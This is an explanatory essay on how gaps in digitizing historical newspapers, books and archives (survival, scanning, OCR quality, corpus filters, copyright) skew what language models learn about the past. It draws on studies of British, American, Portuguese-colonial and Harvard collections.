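# What uneven digitization of the historical record does to language models' knowledge and judgment

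## How writing from the past becomes training text

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a body of text called a training corpus. Large corpora usually include some old material, such as books, newspapers, court reports and official papers that libraries have scanned. The historical record, everything written or printed in the past that survives, is far bigger than the part that reaches a model. Digitization, which turns paper, microfilm or manuscript into images and then into machine-readable text, has gone much further for some languages, regions, periods and institutions than for others. Researchers have begun to ask whether this unevenness changes what models know about history and how they judge politics, values, forecasts and requests for advice. Testing this first requires knowing where documents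 go missing, because gaps that arise in a library need different remedies from those that arise in a software filter.

### Where documents drop out

Anything people never wrote down is missing from the start. In *Chronologic*, a set of test questions on how well models represent English-speaking contexts between 1831 and 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that the written record captures only "a biased sample of past behavior". Zaagsma's *Digital History and the Politics of Digitization* (2022) describes such a bias in Africa, where new postcolonial states founded their national archives mainly on the papers of colonial administrations, while oral traditions carried local knowledge in parallel. A colonial tax return was therefore much more likely to enter those archives than a story told in a village.

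Archives keep only a fraction of what people wrote. Fire, damp and war destroy some of it, and archivists discard more because they have to choose what merits shelf space. Papers without a rich or official owner are less likely to survive. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) gives the example of the Black press in the United States, where economic hardship and political persecution affected what survived.

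Surviving papers then need a catalogue entry, because without one hardly anyone can find them, request them or propose them for scanning. Zaagsma cites a 2017 survey in which European institutions had on average catalogued 58% of their heritage collections and digitized 22%. Cataloguing and scanning also compete for the same staff. Some historians warn that in parts of Africa, slow scanning projects take up so much of archivists' time that unsorted papers may disappear.

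Institutions choose what to scan from what earlier selections left. They weigh fragility, popularity, research value, national identity and copyright, and they need somebody to pay. The digitization of Jewish heritage shows how much funding matters. In Germany, the national research funding agency paid for most of a concerted effort to digitize the printed material, whereas in Poland private institutions support most of the work. Copyright imposes a sharper divide. Texts from before 1931 are readily available, especially in English, and according to Underwood and colleagues, the supply of training text peaks in the century before that date. Scanning decisions can affect training text many years later. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released a corpus of public domain books that Harvard Library had begun to digitize with Google in 2006.

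A model trained on text cannot learn from a picture of a page. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of print into text by finding the blocks of type, putting them in reading order and identifying the characters. Handwriting recognition does the same for handwritten pages. OCR often fails on newspapers because their columns are dense, their headings decorative and their scans uneven. For many collections, according to *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026), the resulting text is useful mainly for loose keyword searches that lead a person back to the image.

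One OCR system cuts each page into separate blocks, about 56 on average, before reading them. It extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scans of Boston Public Library newspapers, while Tesseract, an older and widely used OCR program, extracted 14.7 billion from the same scans. A token is the unit of text a model reads, either a word or part of a word. These totals don't measure the quality of the text. Tesseract rendered a notice about storage rooms as "Ste age Revs s may he found", while a newer program recovered the sentence, partly by guessing at letters lost to damage. Such guesses can be wrong and still read smoothly.

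Researchers usually measure OCR by its character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. The rate varies widely with the typeface and with what the software was trained on. For eighteenth-century Russian print, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports 21.55% for Tesseract and 1.83% for a program trained on that material. Beyene and Dancy report 50 to 70% for modern systems without special training on German blackletter, which about 80% of German documents from 1800 to 1941 used. Specialised training can therefore solve the technical problem for those who can pay for it. But in their review of OCR papers from 2006 to 2025, Beyene and Dancy found that Black newspapers rarely appeared in either the training data or the tests, so developers have little chance to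 notice failures on them.

A corpus can also look nearly clean by the usual measure, the share of wrong characters, even when a large part of it makes no sense as prose. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and tried to correct twenty randomly drawn passages by hand. In eleven, 0.68% of characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved two columns line by line, inserted part of a neighbouring article, or broken off mid-word. These figures are rough, since one person judged only twenty passages and did so without the page images.

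Even digitized text can be inaccessible. When Kocur gathered text in the summer of 2026, the server of Polona, the Polish National Library's digital collection, refused download requests. The corpus therefore lacks what Kocur considers the best Polish press of the period, and 78.6% of the corpus comes from a single library in Kraków. By November the missing text could be downloaded without a login, but models had already been trained without it. Historians have objected to this reliance on whatever text is easiest to get. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Farr (2026) criticises the makers of talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931, for a "concentrated reliance on ready data", which can reproduce the narrow views of certain people in the past.

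Corpus builders next run mostly automatic filters. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. Before training their models, the team removed text that was not in English and documents with pervasive OCR errors, which they detected by checking how probable the words were under a table of word frequencies. Unusual period spelling or a long run of local names would presumably lower that probability too. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the team behind TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913, kept Harvard's scanned books only where OCR quality scores exceeded 92.

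Setting such a threshold requires judgment about content as well as quality. Kocur kept one language test loose because a stricter setting would have thrown out 373 files, including an encyclopedia that Kocur calls the densest available source of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew. A separate limit on Cyrillic letters rejected bilingual gazettes from the time of Russian rule.

Text that passes every filter may still have little influence on a model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its builders decide how often to repeat each source. Kandpal and colleagues aimed to repeat favoured sources up to six times in a run of a trillion tokens and gave less weight to sources that had produced weaker models in trials. Post-training, which comes later, shapes how a model answers, including its manner on political questions.

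### An invented example

Losses at successive stages compound, and the total loss is easy to underestimate. In the invented example below, two regions each print 1,000 newspaper titles. Each percentage is the share of titles remaining after the previous stage that also make it through the current one.

| Stage | Region A | Titles left | Region B | Titles left | Ratio A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
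| Printed | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1 |
| Survive | 60% | 600 | 30% | 300 | 2 |
| Scanned | 20% | 120 | 2% | 6 | 20 |
| Readable as text | 90% | 108 | 60% | 3.6 | 30 |
| Pass the filters | 80% | 86.4 | 50% | 1.8 | 48 |

About 86 titles remain from region A and about 2 from region B, a ratio of 48 to 1. The gap builds up over four stages. Survival favours region A by 2 to 1, scanning by 10 to 1, readable text by 1.5 to 1 and filtering by 1.6 to 1, and 2 × 10 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 48. These factors can help set priorities. If libraries scanned region B at region A's rate, the ratio would fall to 4.8 to 1. If instead the filters treated both regions alike, it would fall only to 30 to 1. No later step can recover the 700 titles from region B that did not survive.

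Representativeness means how closely a collection matches a stated standard, such as each group's share of what was printed, and the result depends heavily on the standard chosen. Region B accounts for half of the titles printed, a third of those that survive, just under 5% of those scanned and 2% of the final corpus. Its share of the corpus is somewhat less than half its share of the scans, but only one twenty-fifth of its share of the titles printed.

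Counting titles also doesn't show what kinds of newspapers reach the corpus. If both of region B's remaining titles are government gazettes, the corpus contains text from the region but hardly any of its public disputes.

### What models learn from later writing

Models also learn history from modern secondary writing, such as encyclopedias, textbooks and web pages. The Common Pile, for example, includes wikis, open textbooks and web text alongside old books. A ratio of 48 to 1 in newspapers therefore does not imply the same ratio in what a model can tell a user about the two regions. A historian may read about a strike in a newspaper on microfilm and describe it in a monograph, and an encyclopedia may then cover it. A model trained on the encyclopedia can give the date of the strike even if the newspaper was never scanned.

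Secondary writing is also limited to what historians chose to study. Historians increasingly work from what is online, as Zaagsma observes, so uneven scanning may affect textbooks too. Much of the detail of a period, such as prices, small advertisements and the arguments of losing candidates, never gets into a summary. Burton Davis, a Microsoft lawyer, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* that libraries hold cultural, historical and language data that recent online commentary lacks.

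Some systems add retrieval, which lets a model search for and read documents while it answers. Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes assistants that answer questions this way from the indexes of major archives. Retrieval can supply a fact that training missed, but only from material that someone has already digitized or described.

The mix of texts a model is trained on may affect its knowledge and its judgment differently. Knowledge means facts the model can state, such as the year of a famine or the name of a governor. Judgment means estimates, evaluations and advice, such as how often harvests failed, whether the governor acted well, and what a government facing a shortage ought to do. A few good encyclopedia articles may be enough to correct a model's knowledge, but its judgment may depend on the balance of a great many texts. If most surviving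 accounts come from the governor's office, a model could get every date right and still favor the governor. This is a hypothesis about how training shapes judgment, and a good score on a history quiz would neither support nor refute it.

### Silences and informal archives

Historians described such gaps long before language models existed. Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, gather them into archives, retrieve facts to build narratives, and decide in retrospect what was significant. Any historical narrative is then "a particular bundle of silences", and the remedy depends on the kind of silence.

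Trouillot's cases suggest that more scanning would not settle the matter. The evidence about a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, was already in the sources, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. Sources and narratives about Columbus were both abundant, and the silences arose because rival groups claimed him for their own purposes. The Haitian Revolution as a whole is a harder case because, Trouillot held, contemporaries found it unthinkable even as it happened, so the sources themselves present it as insignificant. A model trained on perfect scans of all those sources would learn to treat the revolution as insignificant too.

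In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) describe training corpora as informal archives. Like archives, these corpora contain varied cultural material, and the people who select it influence what others can later learn from it. Archivists call this selection appraisal, and corpus builders do it mostly with filters. For WebText, OpenAI kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The builders of another corpus, C4, dropped every document containing any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that this rule disproportionately removed text mentioning sexual minorities and text in African American English. This evidence concerns the modern web, and separate tests would be needed to show how the same filters treat a scanned newspaper from 1890.

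Pretraining datasets resemble archives only up to a point, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Archivists record where material came from and write guides to it, whereas most pretraining datasets carry little or no such information. Corpus builders also select text mainly to improve a model's performance, and preservation is a side effect. Historians who use models as research tools face trouble from both the texts they choose to study and the often opaque data behind the model. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) makes this point about the history of science.

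### Rival explanations

A model might answer questions about region A's past well and questions about region B's past badly because few of region B's newspapers have been digitized, but other causes would produce the same pattern.

The most obvious confounder is the make-up of the modern web. A region whose libraries scanned little may well also have few websites and short encyclopedia entries, so a correlation between scanning and accuracy could reflect either shortage. One way around the problem is to use a historical language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. This excludes the modern web as long as the model's builders prevent leakage, the accidental inclusion of later text in the training data. Preventing leakage takes work. Kocur checked where documents had come from and found thirteen scans from lending collections that hold modern editions. The catalogue's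 date field had flagged none of these scans.

Leakage matters because it can lead to anachronism, which means describing a past period with the words, facts or assumptions of a later one. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of beri-beri, a disease that writers before the First World War often explained as a fungal infection. If a model answering as a writer of 1914 confidently blames a poor diet, its answer may be medically correct but anachronistic.

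Post-training can create or hide a pattern that has nothing to do with old text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training an open family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a further 100 billion tokens strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding. The next stage used long documents, and post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct results. The team made two variants from the same base model (the model before post-training), one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. Both variants had the same scanned pages in pretraining, so those pages could not cause a difference in political tone between them. For a similar reason, Kocur compared the Polish historical models only with other base models.

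Some questions are also hard regardless of what a model was trained on. In the 2025 paper on anachronism, Underwood and colleagues asked three expert readers whether model-written passages were plausible for a writer in 1914. After a round of calibration and discussion, the readers agreed 79.4% of the time. Their score was 0.554 after correction for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. When specialists differ this much, part of a model's apparent error comes from how its answers are judged.

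The form of a question also affects scores. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models could typically recognise when their own answers were weak, so a multiple-choice test would overstate the ability of a model that writes poor answers. Little-documented places are also harder to test, since even historians may be unsure of the facts about them. Researchers who want to trace a region's low scores to missing scans therefore have to ask equally hard questions, in the same form, about the regions they compare.

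## Studies comparing scanned collections with what was printed

In the invented example, both regions printed 1,000 newspapers. For a real region, hardly anyone knows that number, because libraries can count the titles they have scanned but rarely have a list of everything that was printed. Victorian Britain is an exception. Charles Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*, first published in 1846 and then annually from 1856, helped businesses decide where to advertise. It listed nearly every newspaper in the country, with its price, place of publication and declared politics.

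In *Whose news?* (2025), Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues used these directories to work out what is missing from the British Newspaper Archive, a searchable collection that the genealogy company Findmypast runs with the British Library. The copy they obtained in 2021 held about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920, totaling some 150 billion words. They matched the scanned titles to directory entries, then compared the politics of the scanned papers with those of all the papers listed.

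The directories contain about 120 political labels, and the London *Morning Advertiser* gave five of them within a few years. The researchers used some judgment to reduce the labels to seven categories: Liberal, Conservative, Radical, Independent, Neutral, other, and no label. Independent papers declared no party loyalty, while Neutral papers mostly kept out of politics.

By 2021, about 20% of the titles once printed had been scanned. The percentage falls almost continuously for papers published from about 1860 onwards, because the press grew faster than the scanned sample. A smaller share of London papers was scanned than of provincial ones. For almost the whole period, the Liberal share of the scanned collection was about 10 percentage points higher than the Liberal share of the printed press. Conservative papers were also overrepresented, by a smaller margin, while Neutral and Independent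 papers were generally underrepresented by about 5 points. These non-partisan papers made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest grouping by the 1890s, although histories of the Victorian press usually emphasise party politics. To a historian who relied on the scans, that emphasis would seem more justified than the directories show it to be.

The imbalance matters more if the papers printed different things, so Beelen and colleagues looked for the words that most consistently set each group apart, comparing only papers from the same year. Conservative papers stood out for words such as "rector", "diocese", "gentry" and "earl", Liberal papers for "chapel", "Baptist", "miners" and "joiner", and Independent papers for "dairy", "cowhouse" and words about local volunteer soldiers. A collection with too few Independent papers probably underrepresents farms and volunteer soldiers.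 The method counts single words, so it misses cases where two groups used a word equally often but meant different things by it.

The directories also have gaps. According to Living with Machines' *Digitising newspapers press directories to understand the landscape of historical newspapers*, papers that ran only briefly or supported women's suffrage were especially unlikely to get an entry. Several suffragette papers are in the archive but not in Mitchell's lists, so the comparison cannot show what fraction of suffragette papers have been scanned. The comparison also counts each title once, whether it was a daily with a mass readership or a village weekly, because nobody has a full list of issues or reliable circulation figures after the 1850s.

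A separate check also found low coverage, but its evidence of a political skew is inconclusive. Hanlon and Beach (2022), in *Historical Newspaper Data*, took the 1,479 papers that the 1895 directory lists for England and Wales outside London, and searched the British Newspaper Archive for any that had used the word "Monday" that year. They found 449, or 30%. This is higher than the 20% estimate partly because it leaves out London. The share was 47% for daily papers, and a paper's chance of inclusion rose by about 4 percentage points with each additional decade of age. Liberal papers were about 5 points more likely to be in the archive than papers of other or unknown politics, but with a standard error of 4.6 points the true difference could easily be zero. The estimate fell to about 3 points when Hanlon and Beach allowed for a paper's age, so part of any Liberal advantage may come from a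 preference for long-established titles.

### Three yardsticks

The political gaps above all take the printed press as the standard, which is only one of three ideals that Beelen and colleagues compare the collection with:

- **Proportional:** each group has the same share of the collection as it had of the printed press.
- **Equal:** every group has the same share, whatever its share of the press.
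- **Reweighted:** small groups get more than their share of the press, but less than an equal share.

They measure the distance from each ideal with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of percentages. Let *p* be the mix of labels in the collection, *q* the ideal mix, and *m* the midpoint between them. Then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL(p‖m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all labels of p × log(p/m). With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. It runs from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no label in common.

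Their toy case is a collection that is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative, measured against an equal split. The midpoint is 30% Liberal and 70% Conservative, which gives:

- KL(p‖m) = 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.168
- KL(q‖m) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.126

The average of the two is about 0.147 bits. A collection that was 90% Liberal would get the same score, so the researchers also calculate how much each label contributes and in which direction. If 10% of the papers ever printed had been Liberal, the original collection would score 0 by the proportional yardstick.

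In the reweighted ideal, a group with *c* titles out of *N* gets a weight of c ÷ (N + c × penalty), and the weights are then scaled to add up to 100%. The researcher chooses the penalty. When the penalty is zero, the result is the proportional ideal, and as the penalty grows, the result approaches the equal ideal.

An invented press of 490 Liberal, 490 Conservative and 20 Radical papers shows how much the choice matters. With a penalty of 10, the Liberal and Conservative weights are each 490 ÷ 5,900, or 0.083, and the Radical weight is 20 ÷ 1,200, or 0.017. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 raises the Radical target from 2% to 9.1%. The table compares a collection that contains a tenth of each group, and is therefore 2% Radical, with one that is half Liberal and half Conservative and has no Radical papers.

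| Yardstick | Radical target | Score with 2% Radical | Score with no Radical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2% | 0 | 0.010 bits |
| Reweighted | 9.1% | 0.019 bits | 0.047 bits |
| Equal | 33.3% | 0.143 bits | 0.191 bits |

Losing the entire Radical press would barely change the proportional measure. The two measures also give different results for the real archive. Beelen and colleagues found no overall bias against Radical papers on the proportional measure, but a shortage on the reweighted one. That shortage narrowed between the 1850s and the 1870s, then widened again as the press expanded. The trend is uncertain because so few papers were labelled Radical.

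They argue that Radical papers deserve more weight than their numbers would give them, since these papers claimed to speak for the working-class majority. The commercial press had good reason to reflect the views of property owners, so an exactly proportional sample of it would have the same slant. Equal representation, on the other hand, can require more papers from a small group than survive anywhere, and each group's share depends on how many groups one chooses to recognise.

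The Liberal surplus grew over the century when measured proportionally. But it shrank when measured against equal shares, probably because the Liberal share of the printed press fell from almost 40% of titles in the 1840s to 25% in 1920. The proportional measure suits questions about what Victorian editors printed, though even a complete collection of newspapers would be a poor guide to what Victorians thought.

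### Who chose the papers

The political skew also depends on when someone copied the collection. Beelen and colleagues used the library's identification numbers to order the titles approximately by when they were scanned, then recalculated the scores after every 25 titles. Overall, the skew shrank as the collection grew, though more slowly later on. By the equal yardstick, most of the improvement came within about the first 550 titles.

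The early batches favoured party papers, first Conservative and then Liberal. After about a third of the titles had been scanned, the share of Neutral papers rose steeply. The first large project, which scanned about two million pages between 2004 and 2009, served academics. Its selection panel wanted a significant city or regional title from each part of the country, coverage of the whole nineteenth century, and complete runs, according to *UK Newspaper Data*. These criteria are sensible for a research library, but they work against small papers that folded after a couple of years. Beelen and colleagues think the partisan bias was almost certainly an unintended result of the search for long-running, "serious" papers.

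Later scanning catered more to people tracing their families and local history, who had less reason to prefer strongly political papers. The political skew declined as the collection moved from academic to commercial priorities, which complicates a common worry about private money. Beelen and colleagues object that commercial partners can choose titles by criteria they don't disclose, which makes the result hard to judge. The earlier public selection was more politically skewed, although it was easier to inspect.

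Private companies are likely to remain involved in digitization, since the European Commission has encouraged EU member states to pool resources and bring in companies to put more of Europe's heritage online. The early academic batches of scanned British newspapers also still circulate as separate datasets, so two researchers can both study "digitized Victorian newspapers" but use papers with quite different political leanings.

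Some of the selection happened long before scanning began. According to *At Risk* (Smith, 2016), libraries in Europe and the United States have done most of their newspaper scanning from microfilm because it gives efficient access to a lot of content. Papers that nobody filmed are therefore less likely to be scanned, and libraries may continue to neglect the fragile originals. A labour weekly that a librarian skipped when filming in the 1960s could still be missing from digital collections today as a result.

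### Cheap papers and garbled text

Many of the entries in Beelen and colleagues' lists of distinctive words were OCR errors, such as "yeeterday". These errors made up 42.5% of the list for Liberal newspapers and 13% of the list for Neutral ones, but only 1.5% of the Conservative list. They also made up 38% of the words distinctive of papers costing a penny or less, but under 1% of those distinctive of more expensive papers.

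A misspelling enters the Liberal list if it appears much more often in Liberal papers than elsewhere, even if it is rare. These figures are therefore not error rates, and 42.5% does not mean that OCR software got that share of Liberal text wrong. The lists are good evidence that errors cluster in cheap and Liberal papers, but they don't show how much of the text is unreadable.

The researchers suggest that cheap papers used poorer paper and ink, which reproduce less accurately. They have not tested this, and worn type or bad microfilm could have the same effect. Liberal papers are over-represented among scanned titles, but whatever the cause of the lower accuracy, it works against this skew because a keyword search will miss more of what they printed. Counting titles alone would not reveal this loss. If corpus builders then discard badly read pages, cheap papers could drop out of training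 text even where libraries have scanned every issue.

### Regions and institutions

In the United States, coverage varies enormously from one state to the next. Hanlon and Beach compared the Ayer directory for 1910 with Newspapers.com, a commercial archive and the main source for American economic historians. They checked four states:

| State | Papers listed in 1910 | Found on Newspapers.com | Share |
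|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 627 | 434 | 69% |
| Alabama | 253 | 90 | 36% |
| Washington | 371 | 32 | 9% |
| Massachusetts | 688 | 14 | 2% |

Massachusetts had more newspapers than any of the other three, but almost none of its newspapers are in the archive. Adding a second large commercial database raised its share to only 4%. A rich, well-documented region can therefore be nearly absent from the most widely used source.

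As in Britain, papers affiliated with a political party were more likely to be in the archive. Across the four states, Democratic papers were 23 percentage points more likely to be included than papers outside the named categories, and Republican papers were 17 points more likely. Trade and religious papers were almost 30 points less likely to be included. The gap was similar for foreign-language papers, but Hanlon and Beach searched for an English word, so they may have missed some that are in the archive.

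Black newspapers were 21 percentage points less likely to be included overall, but the gap was only about 6 points within Alabama, well within the margin of error, and close to zero in Massachusetts and Washington. There is no estimate for Nebraska, by far the best-covered state, presumably because the sample there contained no Black papers. The overall gap may therefore reflect where Black papers were published more than how archives treated them within a state. Readers are missing the same papers either way, but if location is the main cause, scanning more papers from poorly covered states might help more than changing the selection rules within each state.

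No directory covers the world's newspapers or archives in this way. Zaagsma (2023), in *‘Historical Research in the Digital Age’, Part 5*, identifies only one global overview, *A New Age of Culture*, a 2016 Economist Intelligence Unit report commissioned by Google. It covered 243 heritage institutions in 22 countries, ranked Europe and North America highest, and found digitization extremely uneven between and within countries. The report averaged eleven institutions per country, too few for precise national rates, and is now ten years old.

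Newer work hasn't filled the gap. HERITALISE's *State-of-the-Art Review* (2025) reports on a survey with 423 respondents from all continents, but the survey covers how institutions digitize and what they need, not how much of their holdings they have scanned. The ICON database was another possible basis for a world count. The Center for Research Libraries' *Publishers to Provide CRL Metadata from Newspaper Databases* reports that it listed 169,737 newspaper titles in October 2015. The center's *ICON* page now describes the database as no longer actively supported.

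Europe has better figures, though they are also old and easy to misread. A 2017 survey put the digitized share of European collections at 22%. Europeana's *Charting trends in digitisation of heritage collections* reports that the same survey found that 82% of institutions had some digital collection. The 82% figure counts a museum with one scanned album the same as a library with a million scanned pages.

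Such differences can arise even within a single archive. *Introduction to Knowledge Production in the Black and African Digital Humanities* (Błoch, Martos Oms and Santana, 2025) examines the Arquivo Histórico Ultramarino in Lisbon, which holds correspondence between the Portuguese crown and its colonies. Intensive work on Brazil's records began in 1983, and Portugal and Brazil made a formal agreement in 1995. By 2006 the project had produced 31 digital inventories, and UNESCO has funded it since 2015.

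The African records had no such sponsor. Several funders worked on them separately, with scattered results. By 2024 the archive had put all its documents from Cabo Verde online and some of those from Angola and Guinea. It had neither scanned nor microfilmed those from Mozambique. The same institution in the same city held all of this material, so climate, war and technical skill cannot explain the difference. Money and diplomatic interest seem more likely causes.

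Scanning the Lisbon archive would still mostly reproduce the view of colonial officials. Some of the papers that African rulers kept have been lost, and others are hard to find. The royal archive of the Kongo, which visitors had described in the nineteenth century, burned or was otherwise destroyed in a war in 1918. The Dembos states, north-east of Luanda, left letters, wills and court records that mix Portuguese with Kimbundu, a local language. An ethnological mission took a collection of these to Lisbon in 1934. The collection is now online, but the catalogue lists its language as Portuguese only, so anyone searching for Kimbundu texts would miss it.

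The source of funding also affects digitization in Africa itself. Mass digitization happens mainly in richer countries, as Zaagsma notes, while projects elsewhere tend to be smaller and depend more on charities. Błoch and colleagues say the result is short projects that focus on rescuing endangered documents, with too little support for the archives that have to look after the originals. These projects can save papers that would otherwise rot, so the criticism is mainly about what happens after the scanning. In some countries, politics is a bigger obstacle than money. Błoch and colleagues report that governments in Angola, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, among others, often refuse to open public archives for political reasons.

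Libraries abroad are unlikely to make up the shortfall for newspapers. *Access to Print, Digitized, and Born-Digital Newspapers from Africa* describes how North American libraries drastically cut their purchases of printed foreign papers and put their money into electronic access. But much of the news in poorer countries still appeared only in print, and nobody will be able to scan those issues later if they aren't collected now.

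### Copyright and the twentieth century

Libraries have left older material unscanned mostly for lack of money, and for much of the twentieth century they also lack permission. In the United States, works published before 1931 are in the public domain as of December 2026, because copyright for works that old lasts 95 years. Works from 1931 will join them on 1 January 2027. Some later newspapers are also free to use because their publishers did not renew the copyright, but someone has to check each one.

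Tanner (2017), in *How much newspaper content is digitized?*, cites a 2012 survey in which 27 of 47 European libraries had set a cut-off date and would not put scans of newspapers published after it on the web.

To measure roughly what happens around such limits, Hanlon and Beach searched several databases for "Monday" in April 2022 and divided each decade's hits by the population. The table shows hits per thousand people. Chronicling America is the Library of Congress's free collection.

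| Decade | British Newspaper Archive | Newspapers.com | Chronicling America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 179 | 171 | 26 |
| 1910s | 113 | 180 | 24 |
| 1920s | 86 | 167 | 9 |
| 1930s | 91 | 154 | 2 |
| 1950s | 43 | 174 | 2 |

The British figures are in articles and the American ones are in pages, so only the changes within each column are comparable. Chronicling America, the free American collection, almost disappears after the 1920s, while the commercial one stays about as large. American newspapers kept printing after 1930, so the drop in Chronicling America must come from what the library included. Hanlon and Beach give no cause, but copyright fits the timing well. The British decline is harder to interpret because it begins in the 1910s, when newspapers were also merging and closing. Beelen and colleagues mention both mergers and copyright as possible reasons for the thinner sample after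 1900.

Copyright therefore limits who can use text even when it has been digitized. A Newspapers.com subscriber can read about the 1950s in detail, but somebody assembling a corpus from free sources would find a great deal about 1905, much less about 1935, and plenty again only for the years after publishers began putting their work on the web.

### From collections to models

These studies measure collections, and a collection can only affect a model if its text reaches the training corpus. The text in commercial newspaper archives may never have done so. Chronicling America was the only database Hanlon and Beach knew of in 2022 that let researchers download the text of its articles. Researchers had to use the others through a search portal, although they could sometimes get around this by web scraping. *The New York Times*, *The Times* of London and other leading papers usually kept their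 back issues in their own separate archives. Harvard's scanned books, by contrast, were released as a ready-made corpus.

Historians who search the British Newspaper Archive see a 10-point Liberal surplus, but a chatbot's training text may not have the same surplus. For an American model, Chronicling America's thin coverage after the 1920s may matter more than Newspapers.com's poor coverage of Massachusetts, because anyone can download Chronicling America.

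Błoch and colleagues tried to trace the gap's effect on software. They trained a program to pick out names and titles in documents from the Lisbon archive, where it was right 96.5% of the time. It failed on a line from the Dembos papers containing *soba*, *dembo* and *mane*, words for local rulers. When the researchers replaced the African terms with European Portuguese equivalents, the program labelled everything correctly. The rest of the line hadn't changed, so old-fashioned Portuguese could not have been the problem. The training sample included African records, but documents from the Brazilian and Portuguese catalogues dominated it.

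They also asked six general-purpose language models, including GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain eight Kimbundu terms from another Angolan collection. The models first received only the word and its language, then the passage it came from, and finally the date and region as well. For most of the terms, no model gave the right meaning even with all this information. The models did better on *sanzala*, which originally meant a community, but most relied on Brazilian sources, where a variant of the word came to mean the slave quarters on a plantation.

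This is suggestive, but eight words is a small sample, and Kimbundu is also scarce on the modern web. The models might have failed just as badly even if the Lisbon archive had scanned every African page it owns. A stronger test would pair each Kimbundu term with an equally rare word from the well-scanned Brazilian records and check whether each word appears in the model's training text.

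## Studies of the historical text in training corpora

Researchers can check whether a word appears in a model's training text only if someone has published and described the corpus. The best-documented corpus of old print is Institutional Books 1.0, which consists of Harvard Library volumes scanned through the Google Books project. Cargnelutti and colleagues worked from a list of 1,075,899 volumes and released 983,004 of them, about 242 billion tokens.

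### One university's books

English makes up 43.8% of the tokens in the collection, German 17.3% and French 14.0%, for a total of about 75%. Spanish makes up 2.2%, less than Latin. The team's software detected 379 languages, but only 17 have more than a billion tokens each. The software identifies languages from three-letter sequences and can confuse ancient with modern Greek, though such errors would hardly change the overall distribution of languages.

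About 61% of the volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, and 37% between 1880 and 1910 alone. Another 32% have no usable date. Periodicals are overrepresented among these undated volumes because the team set aside their dates, since the catalogue tended to give the years in which a journal ran rather than the year of a particular volume. Selecting volumes by date under the same rules will therefore exclude the journals.

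Language and literature is the largest subject, with 23.8% of volumes, followed by law (12.9%), philosophy, psychology and religion (11.6%), and science (11.2%). These figures are uncertain because a small language model assigned the subjects from the title, author, year, language and sometimes a catalogue note, without using the book's text. It matched the existing labels for 97.8% of 1,000 test volumes, but those volumes all had subject headings that the team could map onto its scheme. Most of the collection had no subject heading at all, and no librarian has reviewed the results volume by volume. The share of volumes under the history of Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia looks suspiciously low at 0.7%, compared with 2.7% under the history of the Americas. The library has so many German and French books that many works on European history were probably assigned to other subjects.

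The collection's profile comes largely from what Harvard bought and what Google scanned. Harvard's librarians bought for professors and students, which would explain the prominence of law, religion and European scholarship. They presumably gave lower priority to cheap fiction and almanacs. The scanning then favoured old books. Only 1.6% of the listed volumes have a known copyright, although Harvard kept buying books after the 1920s, so the concentration on 1820 to 1920 must have arisen mostly before the team checked copyright for the release. The team could not retrieve files for most of the volumes missing from the release, perhaps because nobody ever scanned them.

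A language model could thus be trained on a German legal treatise that a Harvard librarian ordered in 1890 but not on a pamphlet that sold thousands of copies in Leipzig that year. The size of this skew is unknown because Cargnelutti and colleagues, unlike Beelen and colleagues in their study of British newspapers, did not compare the collection with a list of everything printed.

For some collections, it is unclear how the texts were selected. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on about 48,000 English books, some 5.1 billion tokens, that the British Library had digitized together with Microsoft. The researchers could not establish why those books were included and others were not.

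### Newspapers and a larger mixture

Unlike the Harvard collection, Institutional Newspapers is almost entirely in English. Cargnelutti and colleagues released it with Boston Public Library in August 2026, and it covers 1795 to 1930. Yiddish comes second, with 1.2% of the text blocks, ahead of German and Swedish, because Boston's immigrants had their own press. The team's language detector could not recognise Yiddish, so they took the label from the Library of Congress's catalogue records.

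"Boston" occurs 8.7 million times in the newspapers, about twice as often as "New York". Advertisements make up roughly a third of the tokens. The collection is therefore good evidence of what people in Boston could buy and read about, but it can't replace the newspapers of Alabama or Ohio.

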